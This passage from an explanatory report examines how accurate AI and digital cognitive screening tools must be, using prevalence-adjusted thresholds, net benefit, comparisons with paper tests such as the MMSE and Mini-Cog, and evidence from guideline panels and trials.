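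Missing 5 of 34.2 impaired people gives a sensitivity of 85.4%, and wrongly flagging 10 of the other 65.8 gives a specificity of 84.8%. This specificity is almost the same as the Global CEO Initiative's minimum for detection, and the sensitivity is about 5 points higher. But both percentages change with prevalence, because the panel fixed the number of errors.

| Prevalence | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Share of positive results that are right, at those minimums |
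|---|---|---|---|
| 34.2% | 85% | 85% | 74% |
| 20% | 75% | 87.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 50% | 89% | 33% |

When only 10 people in 100 are impaired, a test can miss half of them and stay within the limit of 5 missed cases per 100 people tested. At 5% prevalence, a test that cleared everybody would meet both tolerances. This limit keeps the clinic's total of missed cases down but does little for an impaired patient, whose risk of a wrong all-clear can rise from 15% to 50% as the condition gets rarer.

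The assumed prevalence therefore matters a lot. The panel's 34.2% is close to the 32% that Manly and colleagues found among Americans aged 65 and over. But the guideline starts at age 55, when dementia is much rarer, so the true prevalence among everyone it covers is probably lower.

Prevalence also affects how many extra false alarms come with each extra case found. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, one more sensitive and the other more specific. In the United States, where about 5% of people had the infection, choosing the more sensitive test meant about 38 extra false alarms for each extra case. In Ivory Coast, where 55% had it, the figure was 1.5. The same arithmetic applies to a cognitive tool. If a clinic lowers the cut-off and gains 5 points of sensitivity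 but loses 5 of specificity, each extra case comes with 9 extra false alarms at 10% prevalence, but only about 2 at the panel's 34.2%.

Bentley and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and specificity should be set locally. A developer can't run a new validation study for every clinic, which is a good practical reason to have a common minimum. But Bentley and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers could offer a menu of cut-offs, which would be easy with software. The developer could publish the tool's accuracy at each cut-off, and a clinic could choose the one that suits its patients.

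### How likely impairment must be to justify follow-up

In *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2016) developed a method for determining how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case, which setting two separate limits doesn't do. They designed it for cancer tests, but it works for any test that leads to a decision. It requires the clinician to say how likely the condition must be before follow-up is worthwhile.

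A doctor who would refer a patient with a 25% chance of impairment accepts three unnecessary referrals for each one that finds a case, and raising that threshold to 50% reduces the number to one. Kerr's teaching slides on the method, *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research* (2021), treat the threshold and the number of unnecessary referrals per case found as two ways of expressing the same preference, so a panel can discuss whichever it finds easier.

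A positive result must raise the patient's chance of impairment from its level before the test to the level at which follow-up is worthwhile. In terms of odds:

minimum likelihood ratio = odds at which follow-up is worthwhile ÷ odds before testing

In a population with 10% prevalence, the odds of impairment before testing are 1:9. If follow-up is worthwhile at a 25% chance of impairment, or odds of 1:3, the likelihood ratio of a positive result must be at least 3. A test with 80% sensitivity can then have a false-positive rate of at most 26.7% (80 ÷ 3), so its specificity must be at least 73%. If follow-up is worthwhile only at a 50% chance, or odds of 1:1, the likelihood ratio must be at least 9, which requires a specificity of at least 91% at the same sensitivity.

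The table gives the minimum specificity for a test with 80% sensitivity.

| Chance of impairment that justifies follow-up | 5% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (three unnecessary referrals per case) | 87% | 73% | 40% |
| 33% (two) | 92% | 82% | 60% |
| 50% (one) | 96% | 91% | 80% |

These minimums range from 40% to 96%, although sensitivity is the same throughout. A test with the expert groups' 85% specificity would be good enough for only five of the nine clinics in the table.

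The hard part is choosing how likely impairment must be to justify follow-up. Pepe and colleagues suggest inferring this threshold from similar decisions doctors already make. In one of Kerr's examples, doctors routinely offer chemotherapy to patients with stage 3 colon cancer, whose risk of recurrence without it is 30%. A marker that identified stage 1 patients with the same risk could justify offering them the same treatment. For cognitive tools, a panel could look at current referrals to memory clinics. If 40% of the people referred turn out to be impaired, and clinics consider that rate acceptable, at least 40% of the people an AI tool flags should be impaired too.

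The minimum also depends on what follows a positive result. Kerr calculates that a marker for ovarian cancer that led straight to surgery would need a likelihood ratio of 444, if doctors were willing to accept nine unnecessary operations for each cancer found. If patients had an ultrasound scan between the marker test and surgery, a ratio of 10.6 would be enough for the marker. That holds only if the errors of the marker and the scan are independent, which Kerr calls a "big assumption". This assumption would be less safe for two cognitive tests in a row, since a healthy person with little schooling may score badly on both.

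One weakness of the method is that a test can reach the minimum likelihood ratio while missing most cases. At 10% prevalence, a test that detected 9% of impaired people and wrongly flagged 3% of the others would have the required ratio of 3. Korevaar and colleagues suggest also limiting how many people must be tested to produce one positive result. That number would be 28 for this test and about 3 for a test with 80% sensitivity and 73% specificity.

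### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how far a test is above or below the minimum. It counts the cases that the test finds and subtracts the false alarms, after scaling them down to reflect how much less each one matters. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a 2026 paper on software that screens for opioid misuse, uses this standard formula:

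net benefit = (cases found ÷ people tested) − (false alarms ÷ people tested) × odds at which follow-up is worthwhile

The odds of disease at which a patient would accept treatment show how the patient weighs an untreated disease against an unnecessary treatment. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a patient who would accept treatment at a 5% chance of disease, or odds of 1:19. For that patient, an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

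In the earlier example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity is used on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are impaired. It finds 80 cases and raises 135 false alarms. For a doctor who would refer at a 25% chance of impairment, three false alarms cancel out one case, so the test is worth 80 − 45 = 35 cases per 1,000 people, a net benefit of 0.035. For a doctor who would refer only at a 50% chance, each false alarm cancels out a whole case. The result is 80 − 135 = −55, so that doctor would do better without the test. Pepe and colleagues built their method on the same principle, so net benefit is zero exactly where the likelihood ratio equals the minimum.

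A test should also do better than referring everyone. At the exchange rate of the doctor who follows up at a 25% chance, referring everyone would find all 100 cases but raise 900 false alarms, for a total of −200. Researchers often draw a decision curve, which plots a test's net benefit against the chance of impairment that justifies follow-up. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that these plots commonly include lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The test is useful wherever its curve is above both lines.

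The test in this example is useful to doctors who would refer a patient once the chance of impairment reaches a threshold between about 2.5% and 37%. A doctor with a lower threshold should refer everyone, since even people with a negative result have a 2.5% chance of impairment. A doctor with a higher threshold should not use the test, because a positive result doesn't raise the chance that far. At 20% prevalence, the useful range is about 6% to 57%.

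These ranges are wide, so a test that just meets the expert groups' minimum for detection would help doctors with very different preferences. But the formula leaves out the time and money the test takes, so a small positive net benefit may not justify using five minutes of every patient's appointment.

### How the panel used its own limits

No test in the Alzheimer's Association's draft met both of the panel's tolerances, but the panel still suggested using either the AD8 or the SLUMS rather than not screening. The AD8 is a set of eight questions, usually answered by someone who knows the patient, and the SLUMS is a short test of the patient's own memory and thinking. Among 100 people, the AD8 would miss 8 cases and raise 9 false alarms, while the SLUMS would miss fewer than one case and raise 26 false alarms. The panel suggested against three paper tests, the MoCA, the Mini-Cog and the Memory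 Impairment Screen.

The panel rated the SLUMS "accurate" even though it raised more than two and a half times as many false alarms as the panel had said it would accept. The panel rated the AD8, which exceeded the limit for missed cases by 3, "inaccurate". The ratings differ because the panel had decided to put more emphasis on avoiding missed cases, since the purpose of testing is early detection.

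The draft doesn't quantify that emphasis, but the tolerances imply a weighting. If 5 missed cases are as acceptable as 10 false alarms, each missed case counts as two false alarms. The AD8's errors are then equivalent to about 24 false alarms, the SLUMS's to 27, and those of no screening to 68. The SLUMS does better than the AD8 only if a missed case counts as more than about 2.4 false alarms. Both tests are much better than no screening, so the panel's advice is reasonable even though neither met the limits.

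The advice against the Mini-Cog is harder to explain in these terms. According to the draft, the test would find 13 to 17 cases per 100 people and raise 15 to 18 false alarms, which is a positive net benefit at the same exchange rate. The panel may have thought that a false all-clear is worse than no test, since it could stop a worried patient from seeking help. Net benefit doesn't include this harm, because a case the test misses counts the same as a case that was never tested.

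A more serious problem is that the panel was unsure how much finding a case helps the patient. It had low to very low certainty that treatment and management of MCI and dementia are effective, and equally low certainty that people with a positive result go on to receive them. Missing a case does little harm if finding it would have helped the patient little, so there would be less reason to accept extra false alarms to avoid misses. The tolerance of 5 also gives a missed case of dementia the same weight as a missed case of MCI, although the person with dementia may be unable to manage medicines or money safely.

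Pepe and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own method, which assumes that costs and benefits are fairly uniform among the people tested. If a marker meets its target, they also want researchers to test it in studies of patient outcomes.

### The American Geriatrics Society's objections

The American Geriatrics Society (2025) objected to several parts of the draft, mainly to its choice of who should be tested. The society read the draft as recommending a test for every English- or Spanish-speaking adult aged 55 and over, with or without symptoms, and found no evidence in it for starting at 55. In 2020 the US Preventive Services Task Force had found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening even people aged 65 and over.

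The Society pointed out that impairment is uncommon even at 65, the age when most Americans join Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It warned that people who are still working could face stigma, lose their jobs or be unable to get insurance after a positive result. It added that primary care doctors are already short of time and that many patients have no access to a specialist who could follow up the result.

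Lower prevalence would hurt the SLUMS much more than the AD8. If 10% of people were impaired, the SLUMS would flag about 35 healthy people for every 10 cases it found, and only 22% of its positive results would be right. The AD8 would find about 8 cases and flag 12 healthy people, so 40% of its positive results would be right. A doctor who would refer patients once their chance of impairment reached 25% could still use the AD8 but not the SLUMS.

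The American Geriatrics Society also questioned the preference for finding cases, suggesting that it could reflect an implicit bias towards detecting Alzheimer's disease now that drugs for it exist. It asked the Association to say openly if finding patients for those drugs was a goal, and noted that the Association receives money from the pharmaceutical industry. It also objected that the panel had favoured the SLUMS although there was less research on it than on any other test in the analysis. The draft relies on a single study of the SLUMS, with 433 people, but it also relies on a single study for one of the other tests, with 160 people.

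The Society wanted the guideline to cover only people who see their doctor with a concern about their memory or thinking. This would also make the panel's calculations more realistic, because impairment is more common in that group and the actual rate may be close to 34.2%.

The Association does not appear to have replied to the Society directly, but its later advice is narrower. The Alzheimer's Association's *Implementing Brief Cognitive Assessments in Adults Aged 55 and Older*, a 2026 guide for primary care, recommends a yearly conversation about brain health from age 55. It suggests that doctors consider a test only for some patients:

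- people aged 65 and over at their yearly Medicare wellness visit
- anyone with a specific concern, or in whom the doctor notices signs of impairment
- people aged 55 and over with a history of serious vascular disease or a family history of dementia.

Healthy people can therefore still be tested from age 65, which the Society opposed. The guide also omits the draft's advice for or against particular tests. It tells doctors who already use a validated test to keep it if it works well for their team, and that test could be one the panel had suggested against.

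The Alzheimer's Association had planned to publish the final guideline in 2025. That December, its *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Evidence* web page still listed the guideline as upcoming, and the 2026 guide calls it "forthcoming". It does not appear to have come out since.

Even the final version may include little about AI tools, because the draft excluded digital tests. The panel's conference abstract, *Clinical Practice Guideline on Cognitive Assessments for the Early Detection* (Tampi, Rentz and colleagues, 2025), mentions only a narrative summary of the data on digital tests. Developers could still apply the panel's tolerances. At 34.2% prevalence, a digital test that just met the Global CEO Initiative's minimum for detection would miss about 7 cases per 100 people and raise about 10 false alarms, so it would exceed the panel's limit for missed cases. At 20% prevalence, it would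 miss 4 cases and raise 12 false alarms, exceeding the limit for false alarms instead.

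## Comparison with the tests already in use

A clinic that already uses a paper test can judge a digital one by comparing their error rates. By this relative standard, a new tool is acceptable if it does at least as well as the test or doctor it would replace, even if it falls short of the percentages an expert group has published.

### The case for a relative standard

The main argument against a fixed minimum is that it can block an improvement in practice. A clinic that rejects a tool because its specificity is 80% rather than 85% keeps using its old test, which may be worse, or tests nobody.

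A comparison also helps because all published percentages vary with the participants' schooling and the severity of their impairment. These factors affect the existing test too, so if the same people take both tests, the gap between the results depends less on who took part.

A new test can also be worth adopting even if it is no more accurate than the current one. For example, a tablet test that patients complete alone takes less staff time than a paper test that a nurse has to give.

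### What short paper tests achieve in primary care

The evidence review behind the Alzheimer's Association's draft guideline shows how accurate the common short tests are outside specialist clinics. Its panel used only the 15 studies from primary care or the community because it considered data from specialist clinics too indirect. The table gives the pooled results for detecting cognitive impairment, or the range where the reviewers could not pool the studies.

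| Test | Studies | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Cog | 2 | 721 | 39% to 50% | 73% to 78% |
| MoCA | 5 | 1,040 | 57% to 98% | 10% to 72% |
| AD8 | 3 | 881 | 77% | 87% |
| SLUMS | 1 | 433 | 98% | 61% |
| Memory Impairment Screen | 2 | 747 | 17% to 73% | 87% to 98% |
| IQCODE | 1 | 160 | 71% | 74% |
| Short IQCODE | 2 | 1,004 | 55% to 80% | 82% to 93% |

The IQCODE, like the AD8, is a questionnaire for someone who knows the patient.

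No test in the table clearly meets the Global CEO Initiative's minimums for detection (80% sensitivity and 85% specificity). The AD8 comes closest, with a sensitivity 3 points too low. The SLUMS detects almost every case, but its specificity is 24 points too low. The short IQCODE may have met both minimums in one of its two studies, but the draft does not show which sensitivity goes with which specificity.

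The Mini-Cog, a three-word memory test and a clock drawing, does badly on both measures. In a population where 20% are impaired, a positive result would raise a patient's chance of impairment to only between 27% and 36%.

A new tool could therefore clearly improve on current practice and still fall well short of the minimums. Suppose a clinic replaced the Mini-Cog with a digital test that had 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Among 1,000 older people, 200 of them impaired, the new test would find 120 cases and raise 160 false alarms. The Mini-Cog would find 78 to 100 cases and raise 176 to 216 false alarms. A test that just met the initiative's minimums would find 160 cases and raise 120 false alarms.

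### Why specialist studies report higher figures

These results look poor compared with those specialists often quote. In two studies that Fink and colleagues reviewed, the MoCA detected 93% to 94% of people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and correctly cleared 94% to 100% of people with normal cognition. The Memory Impairment Screen detected 75% to 100% of dementia cases in the same review, compared with 17% to 73% of cognitive impairment cases in primary care.

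Part of the difference is that these studies compared people who had dementia with people who had normal cognition, usually confirmed by doctors, and left out those in between. According to *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting*, the Mini-Cog's early studies also excluded people with MCI and concentrated on dementia. When researchers later pooled two studies that counted both MCI and dementia as impairment, the Mini-Cog had 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

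The choice of cut-off also inflates the specialist figures. Most of the studies Fink and colleagues reviewed used the cut-off that best separated the groups in their own data. For the MoCA, this was 22 or 23, not the usual 26. A cut-off chosen this way tends to perform less well on new patients.

Even a cut-off fitted to primary care patients may not rescue a test. Kheradbin, Guadagno and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Quick Mild Cognitive Impairment screen*, gave a six-part paper test to 107 older adults at routine appointments in Texas. The best cut-off for that group had 87% sensitivity but only 57% specificity, so the test wrongly flagged about 33 of the 76 unimpaired people. (The abstract also reports that a lower cut-off, taken from memory clinics, had 93% sensitivity and 30% specificity. That can't be right, because low scores on this test mean impairment and a lower cut-off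 flags fewer people.)

### How to make the comparison fair

The best design gives both tests to the same people. Creavin, Fish and colleagues (2023), in *A diagnostic test accuracy study investigating GP clinical impression*, applied it on a large scale, assessing 16 brief tests in people over 70 who had gone to their GP with cognitive symptoms. When everyone takes both tests, only the people on whom the tests disagree affect the result:

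difference in sensitivity = (cases only the new test finds − cases only the old test finds) ÷ all cases

Suppose 200 impaired people take both tests. Both tests detect 145 of them, the new test alone detects another 15, and the old test alone detects another 5. The new test's sensitivity is therefore 80% and the old one's is 75%. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about 1 to 9 points, so the new test is probably more sensitive. If two separate groups of 200 had each taken one test, with the same totals, the interval would have run from about −3 to 13 points, too wide to show which test was more sensitive. Researchers also have to compare specificity in unimpaired people, because a test can always gain sensitivity by flagging more people, impaired or not.

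If the new test only has to be as good as the old one, the researchers also need a margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept in return for its other advantages. Say each test finds 10 cases that the other misses. The difference is then zero, with a confidence interval from about −4.4 to 4.4 points. The new test passes if the margin is 5 points and fails if it is 3. The researchers must fix the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could choose one that the test passes.

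The choice of cut-off also affects how an existing test compares with a new one. *Cognitive tests to help diagnose dementia in symptomatic people in primary care* describes a study in which the IQCODE detected every case of dementia with 76% specificity at one cut-off, and 75% of cases with 98% specificity at another. A tool with 85% sensitivity would be less sensitive than the IQCODE at the first cut-off and more sensitive at the second.

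Whoever makes the reference diagnosis should not know the result of either test, because knowing it could sway the diagnosis. For the same reason, neither test should be part of the reference standard.

The comparison must also use the old test as clinics actually use it, which is hard to arrange. The Digital Clock and Recall is modelled on the Mini-Cog. In *Digital Clock and Recall*, which compares them, two experienced neuropsychologists scored patients' answers by the original Mini-Cog rules. One gave significantly higher scores because they marked the clocks differently. Scores may well vary more among busy clinic staff.

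What counts as a doctor's judgement varies even more between studies. Creavin, Haworth and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical judgment of GPs for the diagnosis of dementia*, asked GPs for the opinion they had formed at the first consultation, using only the information immediately available. Other studies let doctors see test scores and brain scans first. A tool that outperforms a doctor's first impression may therefore not outperform a full work-up.

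### BioCog in Swedish primary care

The most informative paired study is *Primary care detection of Alzheimer’s disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test*, published in September 2025. It tested BioCog, a tablet test that the researchers, mostly at Lund University, had developed themselves. In about 11 minutes, the patient learns ten words, does a timed test of thinking speed, answers questions about the date, and tries to recall and recognise the words. A statistical model combines five of the scores with the patient's age to estimate the probability of impairment.

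The researchers built the model and chose its cut-off using 223 memory-clinic patients. They then applied both, unchanged, to 403 people who had sought help for cognitive symptoms at 19 primary care centres in southern Sweden. Neuropsychologists gave these patients a separate 30-minute set of tests, and the researchers counted anyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below the norm for their age as impaired. By that standard, 57% were impaired.

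BioCog had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82%. It met the initiative's minimum sensitivity for detection but fell 3 points short of the 85% minimum specificity, although the confidence interval (75% to 87%) includes that minimum. The table compares it with four other tests in the 381 patients who had taken all of them. The last is a tablet memory task from CANTAB, a set of computerised tests already in clinical use.

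| Test | Positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCog | Probability above 0.575 | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| MMSE | Below 27 | 64% | 80% | 71% |
| MoCA | Below 26 | 98% | 27% | 67% |
| Mini-Cog | Below 4 | 77% | 72% | 75% |
| CANTAB memory task | More than 41 errors | 78% | 72% | 76% |

The comparison with the MMSE is the easiest to interpret because the two tests have almost the same specificity. For every 100 impaired patients, BioCog detected 24 more than the MMSE, with almost no increase in false alarms. The MoCA detected more cases than BioCog, but it also flagged 73% of the unimpaired patients.

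The Mini-Cog did much better in the Swedish study than in the American review. One likely reason is that the Swedish study counted a score of 3 as positive, whereas under the usual advice a score of 3 or more suggests that dementia is less likely. Another is that nearly half of the impaired patients in the Swedish study had dementia rather than MCI.

BioCog also identified impairment more accurately than the patients' own doctors. The doctors made their judgments after examining each patient and seeing MMSE and MoCA scores and a brain scan. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 85% for BioCog in the same 365 patients. They had even more trouble identifying Alzheimer's disease as the cause of impairment, detecting 56% of those cases and correctly ruling it out in 76% of the other patients.

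However, these doctors had a difficult set of patients. The study enrolled only people in whom a doctor already thought a neurodegenerative disease was possible, and left out those whose symptoms clearly had another cause, such as depression. Doctors would probably score higher across everyone who comes to them with a memory complaint, because that group includes the easy cases.

BioCog may have had two other advantages. The researchers had fitted its cut-off to a similar measure of impairment, while the paper tests used published cut-offs. But BioCog still did better when the researchers used the full range of scores on the other tests and adjusted for demographics. BioCog's tasks also resemble parts of the reference tests, which could make their results agree more often. To check this, the researchers used a different reference standard, in which a dementia specialist who did not know the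 BioCog results rated how well the patient coped with daily life. BioCog's accuracy fell only from 85% to 82%.

With two cut-offs, BioCog reached 92% sensitivity and 87% specificity, which met both of the initiative's minimums, but it gave no clear answer for 18% of patients.

### The Digital Clock and Recall and the MMSE

An earlier comparison shows how a digital test can outperform one already in use without being much more useful. Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Clock and Recall is superior to the Mini-Mental State Examination*, studied 706 people in Bio-Hermes, an American project that collected blood and digital markers of Alzheimer's disease. Several of the researchers worked for Linus Health, which makes the Digital Clock and Recall.

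Bio-Hermes had used the MMSE to help classify its participants, which would have given that test an unfair advantage. Jannati and colleagues therefore reclassified everyone using a word-list memory test, a test of executive function and a questionnaire about daily activities. They then trained models on 70% of the participants and tested the models on the rest, repeating this 200 times with different random splits.

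The Digital Clock and Recall had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the MMSE, and took 2.5 minutes instead of 6. Its sensitivity was higher (67% against 57%) but its specificity was lower (61% against 69%), a trade-off close to what moving a cut-off might produce. A positive result on the MMSE was slightly more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 compared with 1.7. Both tests were far below the initiative's minimums, and the digital test's main advantage here is that it is faster.

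Jannati and colleagues also report that, of 276 people with poor memory on the word-list test, the Digital Clock and Recall flagged 254 at its standard cut-off and the MMSE flagged 172. The Digital Clock and Recall caught 84 people whom the MMSE missed, and missed only 2 whom the MMSE caught. But everyone in this count had a memory problem, so it doesn't show how many healthy people the same cut-off would flag.

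The reference standard may have lowered the measured accuracy of both screening tests. It classified people as impaired if they scored one standard deviation below average on either the memory test or the executive test, and many healthy people score that low on at least one of them. The gap in accuracy between the screening tests stayed similar when the researchers required a lower memory score to classify someone as impaired.

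### AI against doctors

Few studies have compared AI directly with doctors. Byeon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, searched six databases, found 71 studies of AI for diagnosing MCI, and counted eight as direct comparisons. Byeon concludes that AI generally matched or exceeded doctors in those eight, but the review's table lists only seven, and most of those did not test AI against doctors.

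In one of the seven, the clinicians' own judgement was the reference standard, so the AI could at best agree with them. Another used standard cognitive tests as the reference for a speech model and had no doctors to compare it with. A third compared a decision-support tool with diagnostic criteria, and a fourth measured how much AI assistance improved neurologists' assessments. That leaves three in which AI and doctors judged the same cases:

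- **Test scores:** a neural network used MMSE scores, questionnaires and demographic data to detect MCI. It had 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, compared with 47% and 91% for a panel of two family doctors, a neurologist and a geriatrician.
- **Brain scans:** a model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 70% for two neuroradiologists.
- **Language samples:** GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, was right 81% of the time, compared with 41% to 49% for three junior neurologists.

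In the scan and language studies, doctors had to diagnose MCI from a scan or a speech sample alone, which they do not normally do. The results show that AI can extract more than doctors can from one kind of data, but not that it would do better than a doctor who sees the patient in person.

The study of the neural network is closest to what a primary care clinic needs. Among 1,000 older people, 200 of them impaired, the network would find 180 cases and raise about 122 false alarms, while the panel would find 93 cases and raise about 70. For almost any clinic, finding 87 more cases would be worth 52 more false alarms. But the published percentages fit a test group of only 30 people with MCI and 46 without. If that was the group, the panel missed 16 people with MCI and the network missed 3. That gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but its true size is uncertain.

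### When the existing test is poor

A tool can meet a relative standard by doing only as well as a bad test. A digital tool that matched the Mini-Cog would pass, for example, although the Alzheimer's Association's panel judged that the Mini-Cog's harms probably outweigh its benefits. The American Geriatrics Society thought the draft's own figures showed that every test the panel had evaluated had significant limitations or too little research behind it.

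The standard could also slip over time. If each new tool may be 5 percentage points less sensitive than the one it replaces, sensitivity could fall from 80% to 60% after four replacements, even though every tool met the standard. Comparing each new tool with the best available test, instead of the one it replaces, would prevent this.

Defenders of the relative standard can reply that even an imperfect tool could help, because many cases now go undetected. According to *Clinical Practice Guideline on Cognitive Assessments*, clinicians often miss impairment because they lack time, expertise and standard tools, and structured tests detect it more accurately than unstructured judgement. In *Dementia assessment and management in primary care settings*, a survey of 150 American primary care providers, only 21% were highly confident in recognising cognitive disorders and 20% in interpreting cognitive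 tests. In the BioCog study, doctors would have referred only 29% of patients to a specialist, although 57% were impaired. Some of the impaired patients they would not have referred may not have needed a referral, but others probably did.

This reply works well for a tool like BioCog, which found more cases than the MMSE with about the same number of false alarms, but it is much weaker for a tool that only equals the Mini-Cog. In a clinic that currently tests nobody, such a tool would find up to half of the impaired patients but wrongly flag about a quarter of the healthy ones. Whether the clinic's patients would be better off depends partly on how much harm false alarms do, and there is little evidence on that. Fink and colleagues found no study that reported data on the harms of brief testing for Alzheimer's-type dementia, and none in 30 earlier reviews of cognitive testing for dementia.

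## Judging the whole testing pathway by its results

Patients benefit from a cognitive test only if a doctor acts on the result, a fuller examination confirms it, and useful treatment or planning follows. On this view, no level of sensitivity or specificity is enough to make screening worthwhile, because even a very accurate test does not help a patient who never gets the follow-up.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that grades preventive services, has reviewed the evidence on screening older people for cognitive impairment. Its statement, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), puts the MMSE's sensitivity for dementia at 89% and its specificity at 90%, based on 14 studies of 11,972 people. Both figures are above the Global CEO Initiative's minimums for detection, although those minimums also cover MCI, which is harder to find. The panel still could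 not tell whether screening does more good than harm.

### Two tests in a row

A positive result on a short test usually leads to a longer test, so the errors that matter most to patients are those that remain after both. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 older people are impaired. A first test with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity finds 160 of the impaired people and raises 120 false alarms. Those 280 people then take a second test with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the initiative's minimum for diagnostic support. It confirms 136 of the 160 cases and clears 108 of the 120 false alarms, leaving 12.

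Someone who tests positive twice has a 92% chance of being impaired, compared with 57% after the first test alone. But the second test wrongly clears 24 impaired people, in addition to the 40 whom the first test missed. When a diagnosis requires two positive results:

overall sensitivity = sensitivity of first test × sensitivity of second test

overall specificity = 1 − (false-positive rate of first test × false-positive rate of second test)

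Here the overall sensitivity is 68% and specificity is 98.5%. Each test meets its own minimum, but together they miss almost a third of people with cognitive impairment.

Both formulas assume that the tests make their errors independently, which is doubtful for two cognitive tests. If all 1,000 people took the second test, it would miss 30 impaired people and wrongly flag 80 healthy ones. In the extreme case, the first test would already have made all of these same errors. The second test would then miss no additional cases, but it would clear only 40 of the first test's 120 false alarms.

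| Pathway | Impaired people found | False alarms left | People who take the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| Both tests, independent errors | 136 | 12 | 280 |
| Both tests, complete overlap of errors | 160 | 80 | 280 |
| More sensitive first test (90% and 70%), independent errors | 153 | 24 | 420 |

With complete overlap, a patient who tests positive twice has only a 67% chance of being impaired. Real pairs of tests probably fall in between. A clinic can reduce the overlap by choosing a different kind of second step, such as an interview with a relative, who may have noticed a change unrelated to how well the patient does on tests.

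The last row of the table shows why a fixed minimum for the first test can be misleading. A first test with 70% specificity falls far short of the initiative's 85% minimum, but if its sensitivity is 90%, the pathway finds 17 more cases than before and leaves only 12 more false alarms. The main drawback is that 140 more people need the second test. That may be acceptable if the second test is a 15-minute tablet assessment, but not if it means a six-month wait for a specialist.

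### Tests with an uncertain middle group

With two cut-offs, only people who score between them take a second test. The developer sets one cut-off so that few impaired people score on the healthy side of it, and the other so that few healthy people score on the impaired side.

BioCog's 92% sensitivity and 87% specificity with two cut-offs exclude the 18% of patients who scored between the cut-offs and got no clear answer. Suppose it performed the same way in the example's 1,000 people, and that impaired and unimpaired people were equally likely to score in between. It would find about 151 of the 200 impaired people, or 75%, and raise about 85 false alarms. Another 180 people would need a second test. If that test had 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would find about 31 more cases and add about 14 false alarms. The second test might do worse in practice because these cases are borderline.

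The middle group can also be much larger than 18%. Patient Care Online (2025) describes a primary care study in which 1,722 people completed a digital assessment. The test classified 44% as unimpaired, 37% as borderline and 14% as impaired, and gave no usable result for the other 6%. If the clinics had followed up everyone with a borderline or impaired result, about half of the people tested would have needed another appointment.

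### A trial of screening against no screening

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone who needs a second test takes it. A large trial in Indiana showed that this assumption can be unrealistic. In *Risks and benefits of screening for dementia in primary care*, Fowler, Perkins and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 4,005 patients aged 65 and over to be screened or not. They used the Memory Impairment Screen or the Mini-Cog and offered a diagnostic assessment to anyone who tested positive.

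A year later, the two groups had almost the same quality of life, with a difference of 0.009 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.063 to 0.080). Fowler and colleagues also found no difference in use of health care, planning for future care or how often doctors recognized dementia. Doctors had recorded a new diagnosis in 3.4% of one group and 3.1% of the other.

But the USPSTF notes that 66% of the people who screened positive refused the follow-up assessment, and that 42% of the quality-of-life data was missing at 12 months. Fowler told the Regenstrief Institute, a research organisation in Indianapolis, that people hesitate to take the next step partly because of stigma and the lack of drugs for dementia.

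So few people reached the assessment that the trial could hardly have detected a benefit from it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 8% of patients screened positive, which would be about 160 of the 2,008 in the screened group. If two-thirds of them refused follow-up, only about 55 people had the assessment. Even if each of them had gained one standard deviation in quality of life, a huge effect, the group's average would have risen by less than 0.03 standard deviations. The results are therefore good evidence that this programme did little for patients overall, but weak evidence about whether an early diagnosis helps the people who receive one.

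At the same refusal rate, with 66% of people declining the second test after a positive first result, the two-step pathway in the worked example would find 46 of the 200 impaired people instead of 136. A first test that missed nobody would raise that number only to 58, while halving the refusals would raise it to 91. A clinic in this position would therefore find far more impaired people by persuading patients to come back than by buying a more accurate test.

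Doctors can also keep patients from reaching the test. In the study that Patient Care Online describes, 19.5% of doctors declined to offer the digital test, and another 35.7% followed routines that excluded the visits from testing.

### The Task Force's position

The USPSTF gave screening for cognitive impairment an "I" statement in 2020, meaning that the evidence was insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. It had reached the same conclusion in 2014. The panel stressed that the statement is not a recommendation for or against screening.

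The statement covers only the screening of people aged 65 and over who live in the community and have no recognised signs or symptoms. It therefore does not apply to a clinic that uses an AI tool only for patients with a memory concern.

The USPSTF's *Final Evidence Summary* describes a review of 287 studies with more than 280,000 older adults. The panel had plenty of evidence on accuracy and treatment, but only one of the studies, the Indiana trial, randomly assigned people to screening and measured what happened to them.

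Some commenters on the draft wanted the USPSTF to recommend screening because of its possible benefits. The panel agreed that finding impairment early might reveal a treatable cause or help patients plan, but replied that no controlled trial had clearly shown any of these benefits.

The USPSTF is now updating the statement. The first question in its research plan, also titled *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), is whether screening improves decisions, health or safety for patients and their families. Other questions cover the accuracy of tests, the harms of screening, and the benefits and harms of treatment. The treatments now include lecanemab and a similar drug, donanemab.

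The plan covers only tests that patients take themselves, excluding relatives' reports and instruments that don't assess cognition. A very short tablet test could qualify if at least two studies have reported on it. Software that searches medical records would probably be excluded because the patient takes no test. The update may therefore include little evidence on the AI tools that researchers have tested most thoroughly in randomised trials.

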